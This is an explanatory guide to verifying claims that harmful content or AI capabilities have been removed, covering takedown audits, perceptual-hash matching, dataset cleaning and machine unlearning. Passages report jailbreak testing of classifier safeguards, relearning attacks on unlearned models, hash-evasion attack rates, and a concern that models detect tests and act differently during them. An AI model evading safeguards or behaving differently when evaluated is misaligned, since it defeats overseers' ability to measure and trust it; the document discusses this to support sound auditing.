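# How to verify claims that harmful content or AI capabilities have been removed

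## What a removal claim says and what can be proved about it

A removal claim is an institution's statement that specified content, data or capability is gone from a specified place. Social networks make such claims about pictures, companies about customer records, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) about information or capabilities in their models. The institution is the claimant, and whoever checks the claim is the auditor. The auditor may be a regulator, a journalist, a charity or a hired contractor. Checking is hard because the auditor must show that something is absent, usually from a system that the claimant owns and runs.

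Removal claims can refer to very different things. A social network might tell a woman that it has taken down an intimate photograph of her, which was a file at an address anyone could visit. A shop might tell a former customer that it has deleted his record from the data used to train its AI model. That record was one line among millions, and the model had already learned from it when the shop deleted it. An AI developer might announce that its model has unlearned how to make a virus more dangerous. That ability was never stored in a single file, so there is no obvious place to check for it.

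### Making the claim testable

Removal claims are too vague to test as they stand. An auditor first has to establish what the claimant says it removed, from where, from which versions and copies, by when, and how much effort at recovery the removal should withstand.

American law already defines most of what removing the photograph means. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces its rules for platforms. Since 19 May 2026, a covered platform has had to remove such an image, and known identical copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC's guidance for businesses counts social media, messaging, image-sharing and gaming services among those platforms. The object, place and deadline are therefore clear, but the duty to remove copies is less clear. The law requires "reasonable efforts" to find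 them, and the law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that nobody yet knows what that phrase means. A platform might also comply while leaving a cropped copy up, because a cropped copy is not identical in the everyday sense of the word.

An auditor who cares about cropped versions has to write them in. A testable claim might run: "Since 6 p.m. on 3 March, no user of the website or the app can view this photograph, or a cropped or recompressed copy of it, even by searching with the original file." (Finding near-copies takes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.)

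The shop's claim about the customer's record covers its training data but not the model trained on that data. An engineer can find and delete a row in a training set, much as in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that there is no clean way to find and delete a single training example inside a model. The shop can therefore be truthful while its model still carries the record's influence. A better version of the claim is: "Since 1 June the record has been in neither the training data nor the backups, and the shop trained the model now in use after that date, on the cleaned data."

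A removal claim about the model "now in use" has to include a version number, because developers change their models often. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may change during a 20-working-day evaluation, leaving the tested version too different from the one the company releases.

Anyone who can train a model on a virology textbook can teach it some virology, whatever it has unlearned before. A developer therefore can't promise that a model will never regain its skill with viruses once outsiders can retrain it. The developer can instead state how much effort the removal withstands, for example: "The model released on 1 May does no better than guessing on these 1,000 questions, and a specialist with 500 training examples and a day of computing cannot raise its score by more than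 five points." The right level of effort to specify depends on who might want the knowledge back. Bogen and colleagues suggest that whether a method is good enough in law may also depend on whether it takes some unusual, hostile use of the model to expose the information.

### Suppression and removal

Many things that people describe as removed still exist but have been hidden, blocked or made harder to reach. The general term for this is suppression.

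Under European privacy law, a person can ask a search engine to delist a page, which removes it from some search results but not from the web. *Search engine delisting* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a company directory that still lists someone who left the firm ten years ago. The search engine should drop the link from the results for that person's name, but the directory stays on the company's website and may still appear in searches for other keywords. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* confirms that the company delists pages only for searches that relate to the person's name. Delisting can also be limited by region. In the case of John Smith in Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, people outside the UK could still see the link by searching for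 his name on a non-European version of Google.

This is not dishonest. The law provides for delisting, and that may be all the former employee wants. But it is false to say that Google removed the page. The accurate claim is that a search for this name on Google's French site does not return the page, and that takes a few seconds to check.

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that stops certain questions from reaching the model or certain answers from reaching the user.

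The same model weights can appear to have very different capabilities depending on the safeguards around them. Anthropic, an AI developer, provided an unusually clear example in June 2026, when it released one model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable, and when they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In a test where the classifiers blocked such requests instead of redirecting them, Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic said that Mythos, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement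 for the November 2026 versions.

Anthropic makes no removal claim here, and it tells users whenever it switches them to the weaker model. A developer that switched models silently could falsely present the same test result as evidence that the original model had lost the skill.

The filter may still be a good one. Anthropic's test of Fable's hacking did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers, but the company also paid outsiders to try. In more than 1,000 hours of work, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent entirely. Someone who stole the model's weights would not need a jailbreak, because the classifiers are separate systems and would not be copied with the weights.

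Unlearning is an attempt to do better than a filter by changing a trained model (the base model) so that it loses the influence of chosen data or a chosen body of knowledge. The result is called the unlearned model. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay.

To say whether unlearning has worked, researchers need a standard of comparison, and the usual one is a reference model: a model that someone has trained from the start without the forget set. Bogen and colleagues report that the field calls this the "gold standard". They keep the quotation marks because retraining deals only with what someone can identify in the training data, so the new model may still pick up the unwanted information from what remains, and produce it. Retraining is also often prohibitively expensive for today's large models. Xue, Hu and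 colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, put the definition formally. Write *D* for all the training data and *D_f* for the forget set, which leaves *D_r*, the retain set. Training involves chance, so the same procedure *A* can produce different weights each time it runs on the same data. *A(D_r)* therefore stands for the whole spread of models that training on the retain set could have produced. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model *w′* is statistically indistinguishable from a random draw from that spread:

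*w′* ~ *A(D_r)*

Approximate unlearning only requires the unlearned model to be close to a reference model, either in its weights or in its behaviour. Even after perfect unlearning, the two models' individual weights can differ, because the weights of two reference models can also differ from each other. An auditor therefore can't prove whether unlearning worked by comparing the weight files alone.

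The definition also presupposes that somebody can write down the forget set, which is easy for a customer's record but nearly impossible for a skill. Suppose a developer wants to prevent a model from learning how to make a virus more dangerous. If the developer leaves out too few papers, the model may work out the rest, but leaving out all of virology would make the model useless to doctors. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman, since a developer can drop every copyrighted picture of him it finds and still leave in photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween.

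They also find that most of what is called unlearning in today's text and image generators is suppression, which makes the unwanted output less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model can never produce it. An auditor therefore learns very little from the word "unlearned" in a press release until the developer explains the method.

Even complete removal of data doesn't guarantee that a model will never output it. Suppose a developer deletes a telephone number from the training data and retrains from scratch. The new model has still seen many other telephone numbers and may produce the deleted one by chance. Someone who wants the number never to appear also needs a filter, and a filter often has to hold information about what it blocks.

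### What clean tests can show

Finding the content once can disprove a claim that it is gone, but only if the find contradicts the claim as worded. If a photograph turns up on a network on 4 March, the claim that it was permanently gone on 3 March is false, however many searches found nothing. If a model outputs a deleted telephone number, that disproves "the model cannot output this number" but not "we retrained without this number".

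An auditor can prove a removal claim only by checking every case it covers. If a photograph was posted at forty known addresses, checking all forty shows whether it is gone from those addresses. Nobody can list every question someone might ask a chatbot, so the auditor has to test a sample, which can only put an upper limit on how often the system fails.

The ceiling is easy to work out. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all the requests people make would still bring out the forbidden content. An auditor draws *n* of those requests at random, independently of one another, and every one comes back clean. Each had a probability of 1 − *p* of doing so, and the probability of *n* clean results in a row was therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less believable such a run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have given the run a probability below 5%, which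 puts the boundary at

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system passes 300 random tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). A system that failed on 1% of requests would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, a little under 5%.

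If a service handles a million such requests a day, 300 clean tests are compatible with nearly ten thousand failures a day, or just under one per cent. Lowering the ceiling on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Thoroughness also matters when testing a removal claim. If a test detects the forbidden content only half the time when it is there, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, so 300 clean tests show a failure rate below 2% rather than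 1%.

All of this depends on random tests, which auditors can rarely run. To draw requests at random, they would need the service's real traffic, which the claimant holds. So they write their own questions, and the 1% ceiling then applies only to questions of that kind. Charnock and colleagues observe that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs to a model, and that results depend heavily on which techniques the tester uses to draw out an answer. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test. An attacker also keeps trying until something works instead of sampling at random, so even a failure rate of one in a million may not protect against him.

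The rule does not protect against a claimant who can recognise the tests. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. Silence from 99% of residents is much better evidence than silence from 10%, provided that the residents are truthful. If a platform knows which accounts belong to the auditor and handles their complaints first, three hundred clean results bound the failure rate only for those accounts, and the rate for everybody else could be anything. This can happen without intent to deceive. A developer that tunes its model against a published list of dangerous questions will do well on that list, and an auditor who uses the same list will learn little about other questions. Some models may also detect a test and behave differently during it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, raised this worry about the low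 rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Xue and colleagues warn that claimants can also choose which results to publish. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a batch of 300 tests without a failure. If the claimant runs twenty such batches, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. An auditor who sees a batch with no failures should ask how many other batches were run.

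### How far inside the auditor can look

An auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot cannot reliably tell whether a skill is gone or blocked by a good filter. Examining the model more closely requires more access, and researchers commonly distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, like any customer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal activity, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. A forbidden answer that the model never gives may still be almost as probable as the one it does give. With white-box access, the auditor has the full weights and can study or alter them.

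Each level includes the ones below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for things that are not part of the running model, such as training data, source code and logs. This access is important for removal claims because examining a model cannot reveal whether the shop still has the customer's record on a backup tape.

Sources define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model on one's own data as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* does not. An auditor who wants to run a relearning test, which means briefly fine-tuning an unlearned model to see how much of the removed knowledge returns, should therefore ask specifically for fine-tuning access. Black-box access can also vary, since only some developers let testers switch the filters off. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders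 often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

Choosing the wrong check can be as misleading as having too little access. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. The table pairs common claims with checks that can provide evidence for or against them. One of these checks is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data.

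| The claim | Checks that suit it | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| This image is off the service | Visits to the known addresses; a search for copies by perceptual hash | An ordinary account; for private areas, the platform's help |
| The platform removes what users report | Test reports from accounts the platform cannot recognise, with a clock running | Ordinary accounts |
| The AI service no longer gives this output | Repeated and varied requests to the live service | Black-box |
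| This record no longer influences the model | Membership inference; comparison with a reference model | Usually grey-box, plus the forget set |
| The model has lost this knowledge | Questions in many forms; relearning tests; inspection of the weights | Black-box for the questions, fine-tuning or white-box for the rest |
| The company has deleted the data or the old model | Inspection of storage, backups and logs; proofs about the deletion process | Outside-the-box |

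## Checking whether known images are gone by matching fingerprints

An auditor who knows a photograph's address can visit it to see whether the photograph is still there. But someone may have posted copies at addresses the auditor doesn't know, and nobody can look through millions of images by eye. Software can search for copies by reducing each image to a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and comparing the codes. This works only for known images, because somebody must already have the picture, or at least its hash, to compare against.

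### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file's exact contents. SHA-1, an old and common one, turns a file of any size into 160 bits. Changing a single pixel flips about half of those bits, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Barring deliberate forgery, two files with the same SHA-1 hash are identical, so a match is excellent evidence that a known image is still there. A failure to match is very weak evidence that the image is gone, because many platforms recompress pictures on upload, which changes the hash even though the picture looks the same.

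A platform may need only cryptographic hashes if "identical copies" in the Take It Down Act means identical files. An auditor who also wants to find resized or recompressed copies needs a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the image changes slightly.

The easiest perceptual hash to study is PDQ, because its code is public. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release and explained that such hashes can show whether two files are the same or similar even without the original image. Someone can therefore ask for a search without handing over an intimate photograph. A version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software for the programming language Go, computes the hash in five steps:

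1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Throw away the colour and keep the brightness.
3. Blur the result and shrink it again, to 64 × 64.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, running from broad sweeps of light and dark to fine ripples. Keep a 16 × 16 block of the broad ones, which gives 256 numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present.
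5. Find the median of the 256 numbers. Write a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

Recompressing or resizing a picture mostly disturbs its fine detail, which PDQ has discarded by the end of step 4. Few of the 256 numbers cross the median, so few bits change. But cropping shifts everything in the frame, which alters the broad patterns too.

PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which is low when the picture is nearly uniform, such as a photo of a blank wall. The hash of such a picture contains very little information, so an auditor should not trust a match based on it.

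To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions at which their bits differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ at the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. Meta recommends in its PDQ documentation, quoted on pkg.go.dev, treating two hashes as a match when their distance is 31 or less, which means at least 225 of the 256 bits must agree. A higher threshold matches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

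Much less is public about PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 70 companies use it, including Cloudflare and Dropbox, and that its hashes are 1,152 bits long. Microsoft has not published the source code and makes users sign non-disclosure agreements. When a platform says it searched for copies with PhotoDNA and found none, an outsider usually can't repeat the search or measure how often the tool misses copies.

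### False matches in a large collection

The false-match rate at a threshold of 31 bits has to be measured on real pictures, and it depends heavily on which pictures the tester chooses. If every bit were set by a fair coin toss, two 256-bit hashes would differ in about 128 places on average, and the chance that they differed in 31 or fewer would be roughly 1 in 10³⁷. False matches are more likely than that in practice because unrelated pictures can look alike. Two phone cases photographed on a white background, for example, have most of their light and dark areas in common, and so most of their bits.

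Small error rates add up quickly because a platform compares every upload with every hash on its list. Write *N* for the number of listed hashes and *p* for the average probability that an unrelated picture matches any one of them. Then

expected false matches per upload = *N* × *p*

With a million listed hashes and a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million per pair, the expected number of false matches per upload is 1,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.01, or about one for every 100 uploads. A service that receives ten million innocent pictures a day would get about 100,000 false matches a day. If another 1,000 uploads that day were listed images and the software caught all of them, only about 1% of its matches would be correct. To reduce false matches to one per million uploads, the service would need a false-match rate of 1 in a trillion per pair.

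The auditor's task is much easier. If she is looking for copies of one photograph among ten million pictures on a service, she makes ten million comparisons, and at a false match rate of 1 in 100 million she should expect 0.1 false matches. She can therefore raise the threshold and look at every match herself. Her main worry is the copies that the software misses.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured both kinds of error for 21 ways of fingerprinting images. They built a list of 98,985 pictures, nearly all photographs of products for sale online. They altered 2,000 of the listed pictures in 35 ways, and altered pictures that were not on the list in the same ways. For each method, they used half of the unlisted pictures to set the threshold that gave a chosen false-match rate, then counted how many altered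 copies of listed pictures the method still recognised.

At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million per pair, PDQ recognised 49.5% of the altered copies. That rose to 54.6% when the software also tried mirror images and quarter turns. The 64-bit version of pHash, an older method that inspired PDQ, recognised 37.3%. A neural network trained specifically to detect copies did best, at 75.5%.

At a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million, as in the example above, neither 64-bit pHash nor the 64-bit code of the ISCC, an international standard for identifying content, recognised any images. Even the strictest threshold, a distance of zero, which accepts only identical codes, let through too many unrelated pictures to meet that rate. A claimant that has checked a list of a million images with one of these short codes has therefore either accepted many false matches or missed nearly all the true ones.

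The benchmark had too few pictures to measure false-match rates below 1 in 100 million. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that, for a list of ten million images, a rate of 1 in a billion per pair would keep the chance of a false match below 1% per query, but they note that they couldn't test a rate that low. If a vendor quotes a rate of 1 in a trillion, an auditor should ask how many comparisons produced it.

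PDQ handled recompression, resizing and changes in brightness or colour almost perfectly. Its failures were concentrated among copies whose framing had changed, such as crops and screenshots. The benchmark contained many of those, so the 49.5% is not the share of reposted photographs that PDQ finds. PDQ will usually recognise a picture that someone has merely saved and posted again. The score also depends heavily on which pictures are on the list. The researchers got 49.5% after removing near-duplicates from the list, such as the same artwork on two models of phone case. When they left these in and counted them as different pictures, PDQ's score fell to 21.4%, because the threshold had to become strict enough to tell them apart.

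A PDQ search that finds no matches is good evidence that recompressed copies of the photograph are gone, but weak evidence that cropped copies are. The neural networks were much better at matching cropped copies, so an auditor who has included them in the removal claim should also run one of those networks.

### Deliberate tampering

The copies discussed so far were changed unintentionally, through ordinary use. But some people alter a picture on purpose to get it past a filter, and others might alter an innocent picture to set the filter off. Two studies of these attacks seem to contradict each other.

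In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) examined NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple designed to detect images of child sexual abuse on people's devices before the images were uploaded to iCloud. The researchers extracted its neural network from a Mac and hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for a list of forbidden images. They then tried to give 10,000 unrelated pictures the same hash as one of the dog photographs, with as little visible change as possible, and succeeded with about 90% of them. They concluded that this kind of hashing was generally not ready for scanning people's devices.

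Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash three years later and reported that all three had "significant robustness". Their attempts to make a picture match a chosen hash all failed.

The difference comes mostly from what each study assumed about the attacker. Struppek and colleagues had full access to the network and could calculate how each pixel affected the hash. The attacker in the 2024 study could only submit a picture and see its hash, with about 5,000 tries per picture and a limit on how much the picture could change. Both assumptions are reasonable. A well-funded group that has obtained a copy of the algorithm is more like the first attacker, and a person posting from a phone is more like the second.

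Even so, the 2024 results are less reassuring than their summary. Madden and colleagues tried to avoid matches as well as force them. Their most successful attack worked on 1% of pictures with PDQ, 28% with NeuralHash and 92% with PhotoDNA. It is fair to call PDQ "robust" on these results, but odd to say the same of PhotoDNA. Adding random changes to PhotoDNA's hashes cut the 92% to 27%, but this was a defence the researchers were proposing, so an auditor can't use the lower figure to judge PhotoDNA as companies use it now. The sample was also small, at 100 pictures.

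PDQ's 1% also needs a caveat, because the study justifies limiting its attacker by saying these algorithms are proprietary, but Facebook published PDQ's code in 2019. When Kazempourradi and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of PDQ, between 22% and 97% of pictures escaped detection, depending on how much change they allowed. Even then, attempts to make an unrelated picture match a chosen one worked at most 6% of the time.

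A search that finds no matches is therefore good evidence that people who don't think about detection aren't reposting the picture, but weak evidence that people determined to keep it online have failed. A person still needs to review any match, particularly where someone might gain by framing an innocent user.

Another attack is to rebuild a picture from its hash, which matters to anyone who shares hashes in place of photographs. In the 2026 benchmark's test of this attack on PDQ, the rebuilt thumbnails identified the right original among 5,000 in 0.2% of cases, about ten times the rate expected by chance. Madden and colleagues could rebuild rough faces from PhotoDNA hashes, but not well enough to recognise the person. Sharing a hash with an auditor is much safer than sharing the photograph, but it still reveals some information about it.

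### Measuring reappearance with a crawler

A single search can't show whether a removed image later reappears, so someone has to keep searching. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, has done this since 2017 with Project Arachnid, a crawler that automatically visits web pages to look for images of child sexual abuse.

The crawler starts from addresses that the public or companies have reported and from parts of the web known to host such images. It takes the fingerprint of each picture, video or archive it finds and compares it with a database of material that trained analysts have confirmed. When it finds a match, it sends a removal notice to the company best placed to act. It rechecks the address every 24 hours and sends another notice each time until the material is gone.

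This produces two measurements. One is removal time, counted from the first notice to the last day the crawler saw the image at that address. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021), which covers 2018 to 2020, reports a median of one day, but a tenth of the images stayed up for 42 days or more. The Centre notes that an image can disappear for reasons unrelated to its notice, such as the whole site going offline.

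The other measurement is whether the image reappears on the same service at a new address. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that 48% of the media for which it issued a removal notice "had previously been flagged to the service provider". The accompanying press release, *New data-driven report shows depth of internet companies' failure to curb spread*, adds that the rate was above 80% at some companies.

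The Centre's 48% is a share of sightings, but it is easily mistaken for the reappearance rate, which is the share of removed items that someone later finds again on the same service. Suppose a service removes ten pictures, nine of them never return, and the tenth returns at nine new addresses. The crawler has reported 19 sightings, and 9 of them, or 47%, were of a picture it had reported before. But only one of the ten removed pictures came back, so the reappearance rate is 10%. The Centre's actual reappearance rate could be well below 48% or above it, and we can't tell which from the 48% alone.

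Two features of the count push it in opposite directions. The Centre recognised returning images by their SHA-1 hashes, so a recompressed copy of an old image looked like a new one, and the true share of repeats must be higher. On the other side, companies sometimes refused a request because they disagreed that the image broke their rules. A later copy of such an image counts as a repeat in the Centre's figures even though the company never removed anything. (The same report contains a second, unrelated 48%, the share of all sightings that involved a file-hosting service run by the French telecommunications company Free.)

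The figures also provide little information about the best-known platforms, because Project Arachnid can't access most social networks. What it finds elsewhere depends on tips from the public and on where the crawler goes. The data end in 2020, and the Centre urges caution in comparing companies.

Still, the 48% is strong evidence that many companies were not checking new uploads against images they already knew about. Exact matching takes less computing than any other check, and these were exact copies of files that the same company had received a notice about. Removing images quickly doesn't solve this problem. The Centre reported 143,892 images on the image host Imagevenue, more than on any other service in its main table, and at least 90% of them were gone within about a day.

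To measure the reappearance rate accurately, an auditor should set the list of removed items at the start, search the same places at regular intervals with a perceptual hash, and count each item only once, even if it returns several times. The auditor should also report how long the monitoring lasted, because rates after one week and after one year are hardly comparable.

### Images that matching cannot find

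Matching finds only images and videos that someone has already listed, and listing them takes human work. By the time of its 2021 report, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had collected about 37.9 million suspect images and videos, and analysts had assessed about 5 million of them, leaving about 32.9 million waiting. An image that is still waiting can stay on a service indefinitely without being matched.

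The lists also contain relatively few images of adolescents. Analysts can quickly classify a picture of a young child, but they often can't tell from a picture alone whether an older teenager is under 18, and finding out takes time. The Centre believes that its own figures greatly understate the harm to adolescents. Finding no matches is therefore weaker evidence of removal for images of 16-year-olds than for images of six-year-olds.

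Fingerprint matching can't test a claim that an AI service has stopped generating harmful pictures, because an image generator can produce a different picture every time and new pictures aren't on any list. Once someone finds and lists a generated picture, matching can track its copies like those of any other.

The auditor's crawler also can't reach private groups and direct messages, although the platform itself can usually search them and report what it found. People who trade in abuse images often put them in password-protected archives on ordinary file-hosting sites and post the password on a hidden forum, so the host can't read the files it stores. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can see the pictures, so the messaging service can't check them either.

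Apple planned to use NeuralHash to compare images on the user's own device, before encryption, with a list of fingerprints of known images. Security researchers objected that governments would press companies to add other kinds of content to the list, and Apple later dropped the plan. A company that claims an image is "gone from our platform" should therefore say whether the platform includes its encrypted messages and, if so, explain how it could know the image is gone from them.

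### Cleaning a training dataset

Developers can also use lists of known images to clean the image datasets they train AI models on. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries that he suspected led to images of child sexual abuse. He used PhotoDNA among other tools, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of the entries. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

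The removal claim here is fairly precise, and anyone with access to the same lists could test it. It covers only the listed images and the new version of the dataset. It doesn't cover the original images on the web, which stay there until their hosts remove them, or copies of the old version that people had already downloaded.

Those copies become clean only if their owners repeat the work. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that did. They built a new dataset partly from the original LAION links, keeping only those that also appear in the "safe" edition of Re-LAION. This step removed 1.29 million images. LAION's comparison with the abuse lists removed at most 2,236 links, so nearly all of these images must have been excluded for other reasons. The team then ran three programs that detect sexual content and dropped another 1.19 million images that at least one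 of them flagged. Such programs can catch pictures that are on no list, but they make some mistakes. Aubin and colleagues also inspected pictures that resembled known bad examples and found nothing more, but they accept that no filter can guarantee complete coverage.

Cleaning a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from images linked in the LAION dataset, and their weights did not change when LAION later removed links. A developer who says "we now use the cleaned dataset" is describing future models. For an existing model, an auditor needs to know which version of the dataset it trained on and when.

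NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 pictures from the web, is a smaller example of the same problem. Its maker used the pictures to train a program that detects nudity, and researchers had been able to download the dataset since 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found more than 120 images of known victims of child sexual abuse in the dataset, and the site that hosted it took it down after a notice from the Centre. The Centre examined 50 academic projects that had cited or used NudeNet. It found that 13 had worked with the pictures and 29 had relied on the trained program, which still works as it did before the pictures were taken down.

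## Testing whether a platform removes what is reported to it

Fingerprint matching can show that a known picture is still on a service, but not whether the platform acts on complaints about it. Most platforms promise to act. An outsider can test that promise by reporting some posts and watching what happens to them, which researchers call an audit. Posts also disappear for reasons unrelated to the report. The person who posted a picture may delete it, the platform may close the whole account, or an automatic filter may catch it. A good audit has to separate the effect of the report from these other causes, which is difficult.

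### How to run a removal audit

1. Choose or create the test items. Posts that an auditor finds are realistic, but she can't tell who else has already reported them. If she makes and posts her own, she knows their whole history. Either way, each item should clearly break the rule she is testing, because a borderline post that stays up may only show that the platform reads its rule differently.
2. Let chance decide which items to report and by which route, such as the button beside the post or a legal form. People who choose for themselves tend to report the worst posts, and those might have come down anyway.
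3. Leave some items unreported, as a control group. The effect of reporting is the removal rate among reported items minus the removal rate among unreported ones.
4. Fix the observation period in advance, and count the items that are still up when it ends. A platform that removes 4% of reported posts within a day and ignores the rest could truthfully advertise an average removal time of under a day.
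5. Recheck every item from several accounts and several countries.

Rechecking from elsewhere matters because platforms often hide a post instead of removing it. When the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested several platforms in 2024, X (formerly Twitter) mostly left reported posts up but limited their visibility. The ADL gave X half credit for each of these posts, but a test of whether X removes them should give it none. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports removals under its own rules and restrictions under local law, and a locally restricted post may still be visible in other countries.

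An auditor needs more posts to detect a smaller effect of reporting. Suppose 18% of unreported posts disappear anyway. If reporting raises that to 50%, about 30 posts in each group give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If reporting raises it only to 19.5%, she needs about 10,600 in each group.

### The Michigan audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a University of Michigan study, compared two ways of asking X to remove an intimate picture. The woman in the picture could report it under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, but no federal law at the time required X to act on such a report. If she had taken the picture herself, she could instead claim copyright under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that obliges American websites to take down infringing material.

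The researchers used an image generator to make five nude pictures, each of a different invented woman. They opened ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts. They then reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five as non-consensual nudity, with a separate form for every post. The core message was nearly the same on both forms: the sender did not consent to the posting and wanted the picture removed immediately.

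X removed all 25 of the pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity during the three weeks that the researchers watched them. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had faced copyright complaints, but sent no notification to the other five.

Twenty-five is a small number, so a result of zero leaves room for some removals. If X's true removal rate for such reports is *p*, the chance that 25 independent reports all fail is (1 − *p*)²⁵. Setting that equal to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

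*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

The true removal rate could therefore be as high as about 11%. By the same reasoning, the rate for copyright reports was at least 89%.

That calculation assumes X made 25 separate decisions on each route, and it probably didn't. The copyright-reported copies of each woman's picture all disappeared within minutes of each other, which suggests that X's moderators handled them as a batch. If X made only five decisions on each route, the removal rate could be as high as 45% for nudity reports and as low as 55% for copyright reports. The copyright route would still have the higher rate, but the evidence that X never removes pictures reported as nudity would be much weaker.

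The audit had no unreported control group, but this matters less because the pictures reported for copyright had already been up for at least 17 days when the complaints were made. X's filters are very unlikely to have independently found all 25 within the next 25 hours.

The reason the routes differed so much is less clear. Qiwei and colleagues credit the legal force of the DMCA, which is plausible, but the forms also differed in other ways. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more information after a short one in a trial run. It also came with a street address and a link to the original picture. The nudity form asked for official identification, which doesn't exist for an invented woman. If X set the reports aside for that reason, a real woman who can supply identification might get a better result.

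*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 victims about reporting intimate images to platforms, and describes the process as "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". These interviews can't establish a removal rate, but they suggest that reporting fails real victims as well as invented people.

The researchers carried out the X audit in 2024, before the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. The Act's duties for platforms took effect a year later. The audit is therefore good evidence of how X treated these reports when no federal law required it to act, but weak evidence of what X does now.

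### Whether such an audit is ethical

The Michigan team put fake pornography on a public website and filed copyright claims in the names of people who don't exist. Their university's review board classed the work as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. The researchers take this as a sign that such boards aren't enough.

The researchers did take precautions. They ran each picture through facial-recognition software and several reverse-image searches to check that it didn't resemble a real person. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. They made no effort to attract viewers, and the average post got about eight views in three weeks. Their 25 copyright claims added little to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year.

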